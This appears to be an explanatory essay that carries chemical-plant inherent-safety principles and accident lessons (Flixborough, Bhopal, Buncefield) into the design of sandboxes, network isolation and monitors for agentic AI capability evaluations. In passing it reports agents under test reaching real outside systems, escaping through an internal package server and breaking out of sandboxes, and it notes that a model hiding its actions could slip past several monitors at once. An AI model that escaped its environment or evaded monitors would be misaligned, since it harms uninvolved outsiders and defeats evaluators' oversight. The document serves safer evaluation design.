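# Inherent safety in the design of dangerous-capability evaluation environments

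## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the idea of inherent safety

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as break into computer systems or sustain itself without human help. AI developers and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests on new models. In many of them, evaluators give the model a goal and software that lets it act on a computer, then see how far it gets. A model set up this way is called an agent.

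Anyone who builds such a test has to decide what the agent can reach. The agent may need to install software, which normally means contacting a public server. A human attacker could use the whole internet, so a test without it may understate what the model could do. But an agent with an open connection can also send traffic to uninvolved people and companies. The evaluator can remove the connection, restrict it until little harm could pass through it, or leave it in place and guard it with filters, rules for the agent and monitoring.

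Designers of chemical plants have for decades faced a similar choice between two ways to make a system safer. They can remove or reduce the hazard itself, which they call inherent safety, or they can leave the hazard in place and guard against it with add-on controls, which are barriers, automatic devices or procedures.

The choice became urgent for AI evaluators in 2026, when agents under test reached real systems. CyberScoop reported that by August, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and a private cybersecurity tester had disclosed such cases. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and was not ready to resume most of its testing until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

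### How an agentic evaluation works

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it an agent, evaluators wrap it in a program, often called a scaffold, that finds the commands in the text and runs them. *Cybench* (2024), a set of cybersecurity tasks for agents, uses a typical cycle. The agent receives a prompt describing the task, and the model writes a response containing an action, such as a terminal command. The scaffold executes the action in the environment and adds the resulting observation, such as the terminal's output, to the agent's memory. The model uses that memory to write its next response, and the cycle repeats until the agent submits an answer or hits a limit.

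The commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The model itself usually runs somewhere else. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that in Inspect, a widely used open-source framework AISI maintains, the evaluation program runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in as the model requests them. METR, a research organisation that also tests models, separates the two in the same way on its own platform. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the evaluation program is trusted and makes all the calls to the model, while the sandbox is untrusted and never holds a key to the model provider's service.

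AISI's guidance separates isolation into three kinds. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps the agent from breaking out onto the underlying machine. Network isolation governs which other systems it can contact. A sandbox can have strong isolation of one kind and none of another. For example, if an evaluator builds a secure virtual machine but connects it to the internet, an agent can attack a stranger's website without escaping the virtual machine. The agent would be using an affordance the evaluator gave it, meaning something the environment lets it do.

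Defaults matter for this reason. On METR's platform, a sandbox can by default reach only the other containers in the same attempt and the DNS service. Whoever sets up the evaluation has to request internet access.

The remaining parts are the task and the scorer. The documentation for AISI's *Inspect* includes a small example of both. A dataset supplies a series of challenges, each with a prompt and files to copy into the sandbox. The prompt presents the task as capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the model must get into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The agent has one tool for shell commands and another for Python code. It may submit up to three answers, and the run stops after thirty messages. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag.

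That check covers only the answer, not how the agent reached it. An agent that found the flag posted on a website would get the same mark as one that broke into the target as intended. This is a real possibility with public challenges, because competitive players like to publish their solutions, as Ghanem (2025) pointed out in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Evaluators need many runs because the same model can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on another. In spring 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network, and the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). AISI later found that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10. A single run of either version would have given little evidence of its ability. A full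 suite of tasks can involve hundreds or thousands of runs, far more than anyone can watch.

### Capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and autonomy tests

Capture-the-flag tasks are the simplest of the common formats. The agent typically connects to a vulnerable server, finds a way in and returns the string of characters hidden there. Grading is automatic and needs few resources. Ghanem, describing AISI's experience, noted that most of these tasks involve only Linux servers, that the network is a handful of containers that can all reach one another, and that there is rarely any defensive monitoring to evade. The tasks test whether a model has a particular skill much more than whether it can combine skills in sequence.

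A cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises, partly fills that gap. The corporate network in the Mythos Preview test is a range called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours. The range still has no active defenders, and tripping an alarm carries no penalty. Ghanem explained that AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines nested on its own servers, which gives the evaluators close control over how everything connects. A target network can therefore be large and complicated without any part of it belonging to someone else. Evaluators decide separately whether the agent also needs a connection to the outside world.

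Autonomy tests measure whether a model could keep itself running without human help. AISI's *RepliBench* breaks the problem into obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copying it onto new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping that computing power over time. In one task, the agent must sign up for an Amazon cloud account and pass the email and text-message checks. AISI simulated those checks and, where possible, outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. The sign-up task doesn't need a real cloud company, as long as something behaves like one.

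### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

The results of these tests inform decisions about release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines frontier capability assessments as procedures for determining whether a model has capabilities that could increase the risk of high-severity harms. Each of its members has published a framework with capability thresholds. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a model that crosses a threshold gets additional scrutiny, additional safeguards or both. An evaluation that underestimates a model's capabilities could therefore lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too little protection. Evaluators worry a great deal about this error, and they put effort into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability with good tools, good prompts and ample computing power.

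Safeguards make it harder to measure a model's maximum ability. Released models usually come with misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests or actions. If a model fails a hacking task with the classifiers on, it may have lacked the ability, or a classifier may have blocked it. OpenAI gave this reason, in its technical report on a July 2026 incident, for running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym without its production classifiers. The company needed an estimate of the model's maximum ability to design the safeguards. AISI has an arrangement with developers that lets it switch off their classifiers for the same purpose.

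Network access has a similar justification. AISI explained in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it tests models under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, including access to the open internet, and that its agents needed to download tools. OpenAI was more restrictive. Some of its workloads had no internet access. For those that needed to install software packages or read web pages, the company provided an internal copy of the public package libraries and a web cache with centrally enforced rules.

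All of this makes sense as measurement, but a filter that stops a customer from attacking a hospital would also stop an agent under test from doing so. With the filter off, an agent that has been told to break into something, and given every resource the evaluators could think of to help it, runs with one fewer protection than the public version. Any protection for outsiders then has to come from the evaluation environment, meaning the machine, tools, networks, supporting services, targets and credentials within the agent's reach.

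### Hazard and risk

Process-safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk. A hazard is a characteristic of a material or process that could cause harm. Chlorine's toxicity when inhaled, for example, is a hazard even if no chlorine ever leaks. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. For a single kind of accident, risk is often expressed as likelihood multiplied by severity.

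*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) uses a rotary lawn mower to show the difference between reducing risk and removing a hazard. The hazard is a sharp blade turning at high speed. The metal deck over the blade greatly reduces the risk by keeping hands and feet away, but the blade is just as sharp, and removing the hazard would require changing the machine.

The definition comes from physical plants and needs some adjusting for software. The hazard comes from combining a model that is good at hacking with an open internet connection, since neither harms anyone by itself. The model's ability has to stay, because the evaluator wants to measure it. Dennis Hendershot, writing again in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, observed that gasoline's flammability makes it both dangerous and useful, so no refinery can design it out. A refinery can still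 hold less gasoline at any one time. Similarly, an evaluator can reduce the set of affordances around the model.

Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters over many runs. Suppose that an agent with an open connection uses it to do something harmful in one run out of a hundred, and that the runs are independent. Over 200 runs, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A monitor that stops nine out of ten of these actions lowers the chance to about 18 percent, which is still uncomfortably high. Removing the connection eliminates this path to harm however many runs there are, though there may be other paths.

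### Kletz's four principles

Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British chemical company ICI, made the case for removing hazards in a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which he published the following year. He asked whether plants needed such large stocks of flammable and toxic material, and whether they had to run at such high temperatures and pressures. He argued that engineers tended to accept a hazard and go straight to managing it, when they could have first asked whether it had to be there.

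Kletz later grouped the ways of doing this into intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects, according to Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety*. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, restated them in the plainer terms that most engineers now use. The examples come from Hendershot.

- Minimise: keep less of the hazardous material. A European company that used to store many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, built a unit to make it on demand and feed it straight into the next process.
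- Substitute: use something less hazardous. Most makers of acrylate esters gave up a process based on acetylene, carbon monoxide and nickel carbonyl for one that starts from propylene.
- Moderate: use the material in a milder form or under milder conditions. Replacing pure ammonia with a 28 percent solution in water cut the distance a dangerous cloud could travel after a leak, by a factor of up to ten.
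- Simplify: take out complexity that gives people chances to make mistakes. One redesigned process for methyl acetate needed three major pieces of equipment where the old one had ten.

Carrying these over to evaluations takes some judgement, but it is not far-fetched. AISI's simulated cloud company is a fairly clean case of substitution.

Hendershot stressed in both articles that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. For example, replacing a flammable, toxic solvent with pressurized carbon dioxide removes the fire hazard, but the new process needs high temperature and high pressure, which are hazards of their own. An evaluator who replaces internet access with an internal package server makes a similar trade, removing the open connection but adding a service that many agents can reach and that has its own flaws.

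### The usual order of safeguards

Plants can rarely remove hazards completely, so they also rely on add-on controls. Engineers sort all safety measures into four classes, and the lawn mower can illustrate each one.

An inherent measure eliminates the hazard or reduces it until the consequences are tolerable, such as replacing a lawn mower with a string trimmer, which has no blade. A passive measure, such as the mower's deck, controls the hazard by its presence alone, without sensors or moving parts. An active measure detects a dangerous condition and responds to it. Examples include alarms, sprinklers, and the switch that disengages the mower's blade when the operator lets go of the handle. A procedural measure depends on people following rules or training, such as wearing steel-toed shoes to mow.

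Hendershot gave that as the usual order of reliability, from inherent down to procedural, with the qualification "but not always". Very little can go wrong with a steel deck, whereas a switch can jam and people can forget their shoes. Lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare likewise rate active safeguards as less reliable than passive ones, because active safeguards depend on detection and recovery rather than on physical principles. The notes add that passive safeguards tend to restrict the designer more, and that a feasible one cannot always be found.

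The boundaries between the classes are not always clear. A reactor strong enough to hold the pressure of a runaway reaction could count as inherent safety or as a passive barrier. Hendershot thought the label matters little as long as the design is appropriate. He also held that a plant needs measures from all four classes, because it has many hazards and no single measure covers them all.

Kletz claimed less for inherent safety than its slogan might suggest. He did not want to ban plants with large stocks of hazardous material, and he expected that alternatives would often be impossible. He objected that nobody had been thinking about the size of the stock: "we have accepted whatever inventory was called for by the design." AISI reached a similar conclusion after its own incident, when it decided that internet access in an evaluation should need active justification and no longer be the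 default.

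## What chemical-plant experience shows about removing hazards

Kletz arrived at his argument for removing hazards by examining many accidents and near misses as a safety adviser, according to *Trevor Kletz*, a profile in The Chemical Engineer. One of those accidents, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, in the east of England, prompted his 1978 article. The explosion, on Saturday 1 June 1974, destroyed the works, killed 28 people on the site, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged more than 1,800 houses. The main office block was empty for the weekend, and the explosion would probably have killed many more people on a working day.

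The works made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. To expand production, its owner, Nypro, had built a new section that heated cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, to 155°C under pressure and reacted it with air. In March 1974 staff found a crack in one of the reactors. They removed it and bridged the gap with a 20-inch pipe to keep production going. According to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by the British safety regulator, nobody drew up a plan of the modification, and staff did only limited calculations to check that it would hold. The company's works engineer had left earlier that year and nobody had replaced him. On 1 June the pipe burst, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud that exploded.

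The official court of inquiry saw the disaster as a failure to control changes to the plant. Its report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), described the original plant as well designed and blamed "a modification which destroyed its integrity". The court recommended that companies design and test modifications to the same standard as the original equipment.

Kletz asked why there had been so much cyclohexane to leak. He later pointed out in Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009) that only 6 percent of it reacted on each pass. The plant had to recover and recirculate the other 94 percent, so about 17 tons went through the reactors for every ton that reacted. A more efficient reaction would have needed much less liquid in circulation. Engineers already knew that quantities and operating conditions mattered, as The Chemical Engineer notes, but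 they had no concept that connected them.

Kletz complained that the official inquiry had not thought of holding less material, but it did come close. It considered automatic shut-off valves and emergency tanks to limit an escape, and warned that in some plants the added complexity might create more danger than it eliminated. It also thought that companies would often improve safety more by spending money on "making the original plant safer" than on elaborate protective systems.

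Murphy and Ackroyd (2024), in *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, accept that the badly engineered pipe was the principal cause, but add that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable liquid, if the cyclohexane had been below its normal boiling point, or if the control room had been farther away. Cooler liquid at a lower pressure might also have prevented the burst, because the court found that the pipe failed near the lower end of the temperatures and pressures at which such a failure was possible. Less liquid or a more distant control room would not have prevented it, but a smaller inventory limits how severe an accident can be, whatever its cause.

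It also matters which inventory is reduced. Nypro stored 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane without a licence, but the court found that this had no effect on the disaster. The explosion came from the hot liquid circulating through the reactors, and reducing the amount of that liquid would have been hard. Kletz acknowledged that one company started research on this but gave up when it realised that there was already excess capacity for this stage of nylon production. So the argument from Flixborough depends on comparing the real plant with one that nobody had built.

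### Bhopal and its safeguards

The argument is stronger for Bhopal. On the night of 2 December 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC) escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in the Indian city and spread through the crowded surrounding neighbourhoods. MIC is a volatile, highly toxic liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) puts the immediate deaths at close to 3,800. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' (IChemE) *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates above 16,000.

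MIC was an intermediate that the plant made from other chemicals, stored in underground tanks, and then used up in making pesticide. The plant stopped making MIC on 23 October, but one tank still held 41 tonnes on the night of the accident, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), which summarises Union Carbide's own investigation. Between 450 and 900 kilograms of water somehow got into the tank. It also contained far too much chloroform, because staff had sent an off-specification batch there instead of to the tank reserved for such material. As the water reacted and the temperature rose, the chloroform broke down into a mixture that corroded the steel, and iron from the steel sped up further reactions. The contents passed 200°C and gas poured out through the safety valve.

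The plant had many add-on controls for an event like this. The table below draws mainly on accounts from the Loss Prevention Bulletin and the National Research Council. The alarm setting and the role of the spare tank come from a list that *Rethinking Bhopal* reproduces, which Union Carbide's safety director gave at a press conference in March 1985.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition on the night |
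|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0°C, which slows any reaction | Off since June, with the MIC at about 15–20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of heating at 11°C | Disconnected |
| Spare tank | Take contaminated MIC and give a runaway reaction more room | No transfer to it in the company's timetable of the night |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby; a supervisor started the pumps by hand after the pressure gauge had reached the top of its scale |
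| Flare tower | Burn off gas | Out of service for maintenance |
| Water curtain | React with gas that had already escaped | Corroded, and too small for a release of this size |

Some of the six safeguards' failures were connected. If all six had failed independently, they would have been extremely unlikely to all be useless on the same night. Once the refrigeration was off, the MIC stayed above the alarm's 11°C setting, so a working alarm would have sounded all the time. Staff disconnected it and never reset it to a higher temperature. The scrubber went on standby when the plant stopped making MIC, even though the danger remained. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one cause defeats several protective layers together.

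One could reasonably defend add-on controls by arguing that Bhopal's were adequate but badly managed. The Loss Prevention Bulletin blamed the scale of the disaster on the gradual degradation of safety measures that had once been well designed. Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, had a similar design and kept its MIC at or below 5°C. The National Research Council likewise pointed to ignored inspection findings, reduced staffing and poor maintenance. The Bulletin relied on the company's account, so its praise for the original design deserves some caution. The water curtain, for instance, was not designed for a release of this size. Still, a well-run plant with the same tank might never have had the accident.

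I think the reply concedes quite a lot, though.

Safeguards of this kind protect people only while someone funds them, maintains them and still believes the danger is real, and at Bhopal all three conditions had lapsed within six months.

### What a smaller stock would have changed

Kletz argued in Chemical Processing that storing MIC was "convenient but nonessential", because the plant could have used the chemical as it made it. The worst leak would then have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, rather than the hundred tons he gave for a tank. The tank that leaked held 41 tonnes, which is still thousands of times more than the pipe would have released.

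The company's timetable supports him. The plant had stopped making MIC almost six weeks before the accident. If it had used MIC as fast as it made it, there would have been almost no MIC left on site for the water to react with. After the disaster, staff turned all the remaining MIC into pesticide by 22 December, and they could presumably have started in October.

Removing the stock would also have worked without anyone knowing how water might get into the tank. Union Carbide proposed two routes. Workers had been washing nearby pipes without first fitting the metal plates that should have sealed them off, and water may have leaked through the valves. Or somebody may have connected a water supply to the tank's nitrogen line, by mistake or on purpose. A safeguard against careless washing would not prevent sabotage, but an empty tank is safe from both. This is a large part of the appeal for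 evaluators, because the AI agents they test may find routes that nobody thought of.

Some definitions count refrigeration as inherent safety. Hendershot's article in CEP lists it under "moderate", along with dilution. But he also described inherent safety as so fundamental to a design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process. Bhopal's refrigeration fails that test, since staff switched it off. A milder condition that depends on a running machine has the same weakness as an alarm or a pump, however it is classified.

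The chemical industry responded quickly. Kletz reported that many companies cut or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates within a year. This shows that removal was often practical and that companies had been storing much more than they needed. It doesn't show how many accidents the change prevented.

### Buncefield

A fuel depot can't use the Bhopal solution because its purpose is to store fuel. In 2005, petrol overflowed through the vent at the top of a large storage tank at Buncefield, north of London. The resulting explosion damaged much of the depot and many offices and small factories on the neighbouring site. Kletz, in Chemical Processing, called it the worst peacetime explosion in England.

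The tank had high-level trips, devices that should stop the filling when the liquid gets too high. Kletz wrote that the firm responsible had failed to maintain them. Multiple devices help if they break for unrelated reasons, but neglected maintenance can disable all of them, and the tank will look normal until it overfills.

Kletz thought the underlying cause was ignorance. The organisations involved believed that cold petrol could not explode in the open air, although it had done so in Newark in 1983, at St. Herblain in France in 1991 and in Naples in 1995. People who don't recognise a hazard won't remove it, and they will probably also be relaxed about testing the equipment that guards against it.

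The depot's designers could have changed its surroundings. An explosion can't destroy nearby buildings if there are none, and Kletz extended his slogan to people in the same way. An explosion at a BP refinery in Texas City, also in 2005, killed 15 people and injured 170, partly because temporary buildings for maintenance workers stood close to the equipment, although moving them would have required no new chemistry.

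### Counting design errors

People choose famous disasters like these to illustrate arguments they already believe, so a larger sample should help. In *Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents*, Kidam and Hurme (2012) examined 284 accidents from the Failure Knowledge Database, an international collection. Each involved one of six kinds of major equipment, such as piping, reactors and storage tanks. The researchers looked for design errors in each case and worked out when in the plant's design each error arose.

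They found at least one design error in 224 of the 284 accidents (79 percent), and 526 errors in total. The most common were poor layout (17 percent of errors), failure to consider how chemicals would react with one another (16 percent) and badly chosen process conditions such as temperature (16 percent). Only 4 percent of the errors came from modifications to operating plants. About 27 percent dated from research or preliminary engineering, when the designers were still choosing the basic process.

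Kidam and Hurme counted a design error whenever the accident report recommended a change to the process or its operating procedures. Investigators nearly always recommend something, and with hindsight they can usually find a feature that would have helped. The result therefore does not show that better design, and so inherent safety, would have prevented four accidents in five. Kidam and Hurme also noted that their choice of equipment-related accidents may have raised the figure. Two earlier studies of design as a contributing factor found 70 and 71 percent, while older work reviewed in 1984 averaged 25 percent.

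Many of the errors also did not involve a failure to remove hazards. Fourteen percent were missing or inadequate protection, such as a tank without a nitrogen blanket to prevent fire, and the remedy for those is an add-on control. The two categories closest to inherent safety, chemical reactivity and process conditions, make up 165 of the 526 errors, or 31 percent. Even in those categories, the right correction might have been an add-on control, such as a better cooling system.

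The bigger problem is that the sample contains only accidents. To measure the effect of removing a hazard, a study would have to compare the number of accidents at plants that removed it and at similar plants that kept it. Kidam and Hurme were studying where designers go wrong, and their results are useful for that. The results suggest that early design choices affect later stages, but they don't show whether a company with a limited budget should spend it on a smaller tank or a better alarm.

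A plant cannot release more of a chemical than it has, so holding less limits how large an accident can be. This is the firmest part of Kletz's case because it is nearly true by definition and needs no statistics. It is uncertain how a plant's other hazards change when the plant is altered to hold less.

### Methyl isocyanate in West Virginia

The plant at Institute is an unusually well-documented example of that uncertainty. It had made and stored MIC since 1966 and was still doing so in 2008, when Bayer CropScience owned it. In August of that year, a pressurised vessel exploded there, killing two employees. A tank containing 6.8 tons of MIC stood about 70 feet away, behind a steel shield.

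The shield held, and Murphy and Ackroyd cite this as a case in which good design stopped an accident from becoming a catastrophe. But the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that if the vessel had flown towards the tank, it might have driven the shield into a vent pipe and released the gas. The board's chairman called the episode potentially a serious near miss. Both descriptions are fair, because the shield worked as a passive barrier and the plant was also lucky in the direction the debris flew.

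A year later Bayer announced that it would cut its MIC storage by 80 percent and eliminate storage above ground. It managed this partly by giving up two products, which meant it no longer needed the tank near the explosion. Meanwhile, Congress paid for an outside study of whether the company could do without MIC altogether.

The National Research Council committee concluded that Bayer and the previous owners had made real efforts to reduce the risk, but had never systematically assessed inherently safer processes. Most of their decisions had added protections to the existing process. Whether a review considered inherent safety depended on what its leader happened to know, and the committee warned that a company could easily lose such knowledge.

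The committee then compared four options: keep the existing process, switch to one without MIC, make MIC only as needed, or rearrange the equipment so that the plant stored less MIC and moved it shorter distances. No option was best on every count. A process without MIC would have removed the MIC hazard for workers, but it could have yielded a less pure pesticide and exposed them to more hazardous dust. Making MIC as needed would have eliminated the danger of a catastrophic release into the community, but it would have required a major redesign and made the product less pure. The owners' existing process put the surrounding community at higher risk because of the MIC it stored, but it produced less wastewater than the alternatives.

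This is good evidence that trade-offs exist, but not that they are evenly balanced. A cloud of MIC drifting over a town is far more harmful than dirty wastewater. The committee recommended that experts work out how to use formal decision methods in such assessments. It discussed one in which the people affected give each outcome a weight, so that a plant's neighbours and its accountants can see where they disagree. The committee did not choose a best alternative and lacked the means to do so, because a full analysis of even one typically costs millions of dollars and the company's records ranged from detailed reports to undated handwritten notes.

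The study came too late to affect the outcome. Bayer planned to restart MIC production in February 2011, but local residents sued to stop it. A court-appointed independent expert, a chemical engineer, considered a small leak and deliberate sabotage and concluded that the risk from the process was "very low". Four days after he delivered his report, Bayer gave up on the restart, saying that the delays had made it too late for the growing season. The National Research Council described these events in its introduction. The expert and the residents could both be right, because he was estimating risk while they were objecting to a hazard.

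### Moving the risk somewhere else

At Bhopal, a local improvement weakened protection elsewhere. The pumps that moved MIC out of the storage tanks had seals that could leak and expose workers. Operators therefore bypassed the pumps and pushed the liquid out with nitrogen pressure, which Bloch (2017) described as an inherently safer alternative for that hazard. To build up the pressure, they had to isolate the tanks from a carbon-steel vent pipe, which cut off the surplus nitrogen that normally flowed into the pipe and protected it. The pipe led to the scrubber, one of the safeguards for the whole town.

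Smaller stocks can have a similar effect. A plant that buys in a chemical and halves its maximum stock needs roughly twice as many deliveries to make the same amount of product. Each delivery risks a road accident or a leaking hose. Some plants avoid the problem by making the chemical on site as they need it, but that adds the hazards of another production step.

Substitutes have hazards too. Murphy and Ackroyd note that a solvent with a lower boiling point can help hold down the temperature of a runaway reaction but is often more flammable. They also describe an accident that stronger equipment made worse. In 2007, a reaction ran out of control at T2 Laboratories in Florida. The process normally ran at 50 pounds per square inch, but the disc meant to burst and relieve the pressure was set at 400. By the time the pressure reached that level, nothing could stop the reaction, and the vessel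 exploded with the energy of 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people. A vessel that gave way earlier would have released much less energy.

Kletz worried about companies that applied his slogan to the wrong thing. Before a 1998 explosion at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, the owner had moved all the engineers to a headquarters 200 miles away. An explosion at the plant could no longer hurt them, but they also stopped learning about the plant from day to day, and the operators lost their advice. The official investigators thought the move had a lasting effect on how people ran the plant.

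Removing a hazard can still be a good idea, and sometimes the trade-off is so favourable that hardly anyone would object. In 1995 five workers died at a plant in Lodi, New Jersey, while blending a mixture that was unstable in contact with water. The blender used water for cooling and on a mechanical seal, and operators had found water inside it several times before. Murphy and Ackroyd point out that an inert oil could have replaced the water on the seal. An engineer considering a change like that should check the oil's own hazards but would not need a committee to weigh them, though a company replacing an entire chemical process probably would.

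### What regulators have required

The main American rules that followed Bhopal were about managing hazards. The 1992 federal workplace standard for chemical process safety has 14 mandatory elements, including training, written procedures and incident investigation. None requires a company to consider an inherently safer process. The National Research Council observed that this style of regulation generally assumes the hazard is already present and accepted.

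Some local and state authorities have gone further. Contra Costa County in California requires an Inherently Safer Systems Analysis under its Industrial Safety Ordinance, and New Jersey has a comparable review requirement. In Britain, official guidance advises companies to consider inherent safety during conceptual design and to count costs over the plant's whole life, because comparing construction costs alone can bias the choice against safer designs.

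The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly changed its position. The law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) traces the changes from a 2017 rule to a 2024 rule that restored and expanded many of the earlier provisions. The 2024 rule required refineries and chemical manufacturers with the more hazardous processes to analyse safer technologies and alternatives. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, it also required some of them to assess whether the alternatives were practicable and to put certain measures in place.

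On 24 February 2026 the agency proposed to drop the analysis for existing facilities, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). The law firm Williams Mullen notes that the requirement would still apply to new processes. The change was still a proposal in July 2026, and many of the deadlines set in 2024 had not arrived when the agency proposed it.

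Both sides cite accident figures, but neither figure can settle whether the safer-technology analysis works, because the EPA proposed to withdraw it before many companies had to comply. The EPA argues, according to Mondaq, that the older rules were working because reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. A Society of Environmental Journalists news item, *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), says that releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 percent in recent years. The two figures also count different things over different periods.

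The agency's distinction between new and existing plants has some engineering logic. The designer of a new plant can choose a different reaction or a smaller reactor fairly cheaply. Once the plant exists, the same choice may mean demolishing equipment, interrupting production and restarting, which is itself dangerous. The 2008 explosion at Institute happened during a restart after a long shutdown for upgrades. But operators can also reduce hazards in existing plants. Bayer removed a tank of MIC from a plant that was more than forty years old, and the companies that cut their stocks after Bhopal were running existing plants as well.

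The evidence therefore supports a duty to look for removable hazards as early as possible much more strongly than it supports a rule that hazards must always be removed. The evidence for removal is strongest where the hazard is large, the need for it is weak and the replacement is well understood. A tank of MIC at an idle plant met all three conditions, while cyclohexane at Flixborough met only the first, at least with the technology of the time.

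Most of what evaluators of AI models build is software, so they can rebuild a test environment in weeks or months, and the cost of changing an existing one is a weaker excuse for them than for the owners of a chemical plant. But partly reducing a hazard may help them less. Halving a stock of MIC roughly halves the largest possible leak, while halving the number of websites an agent can reach may achieve very little, since the agent may need only one of them to do serious damage. An evaluator who wants the kind of protection that an empty tank would have given Bhopal usually has to close a route completely, or make sure that nothing harmful can pass through whatever access remains.

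## Sorting environment controls and estimating what each contributes

In process safety, closing a route completely is an inherent measure. Few evaluators can rely on inherent measures alone, and relying on any single safeguard is risky, as Anthropic concluded after its models reached real systems during cyber evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had depended mostly on one safeguard, which was setting up the environment correctly. It now asks outside evaluators for a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, explicit limits in every prompt, and a monitor that can end a run.

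The four classes that engineers use for plants fit such measures fairly well.

| Class | Examples in an evaluation environment | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | No route to the outside; no store that several runs can write to; a simulated service in place of a real one | Nobody has left a route open or reopened one |
| Passive | The wall of the virtual machine around the agent | The wall has no flaw that the agent can exploit |
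| Active | A filter that blocks forbidden traffic; a monitor that stops an action or ends the run | The device is on, recognises the action and responds in time |
| Procedural | Rules in the prompt; staff on call; a checklist before each run | The agent follows the rules; people notice and respond |

The last column is the main reason to sort the controls. If an environment has three active controls and all of them depend on recognising a harmful action, a model that disguises its actions well would get past all three, even though the environment may look well protected.

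### Barriers that look like removal

The sandbox is the easiest control to misclassify. It is a passive control because it puts a barrier around the hazard without removing it. Hendershot likewise listed the strong reactor vessel among passive measures because pressure can still build up inside it.

A sandbox works in the same way. The physical machine underneath usually has a network connection, and perhaps other people's work on it, and an agent that escapes the sandbox can reach both. Models have already broken out of sandboxes during tests. If the machine has no connection either, an agent that escapes the sandbox still can't get off the machine, which comes much closer to removal.

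Even then, one channel remains, because the evaluation program has to send commands in and read the results. Anthropic's guidance permits a single outside connection, to the interface programs use to call the model, and keeps the access keys outside the environment. An environment described as having "no outside route" usually still has one narrow channel that somebody has checked.

A firewall rule that drops all outgoing traffic is harder to classify. Under Hendershot's test, a safeguard is inherent if nobody can defeat it without changing the process. To connect a virtual machine that has no network card, an administrator has to reconfigure the machine, but if it has a card and a rule that blocks everything, one edit to the rule restores the connection. Almost every removal in software depends on a setting somewhere, so the difference is one of degree. It helps to ask who could reverse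 the setting and whether anyone would notice. If the agent could reverse it from inside, the evaluator should treat the control as a filter.

A substitute can also introduce a new hazard, as when the agents got out through OpenAI's internal package server. A server that could only hand out a fixed set of files would give an agent much less to exploit.

Prompt rules are procedural controls, but they have no real counterpart in a plant. A plant's procedures are written for its operators, since a hazardous material like chlorine can't follow instructions. An evaluator can give instructions to the agent, which is an advantage, but the protection then depends on the agent, which is also the hazard.

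### Layer of protection analysis

Sorting controls ranks them by preference but doesn't measure how much each one contributes. Chemical companies estimate this with layer of protection analysis, which several of them developed separately in the 1990s. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a textbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), combined their versions. It reports that companies had sometimes decided how many safeguards were enough based on emotional appeals, or on who was loudest or most persistent.

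The method takes one accident scenario at a time. It starts with the initiating frequency, which is how often something goes wrong that could lead to the accident. Each layer of protection then has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. The basic calculation is a multiplication:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

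Kazarians and Busby (2018), in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry*, list typical values from the Center's 2015 guidelines. A spring-operated relief valve fails 1 time in 100, and a pair of them 1 time in 1,000. A safety interlock, a check valve and a person responding to an abnormal condition each fail 1 time in 10. For the initiating event, they expect an ordinary control loop to fail about once in ten years.

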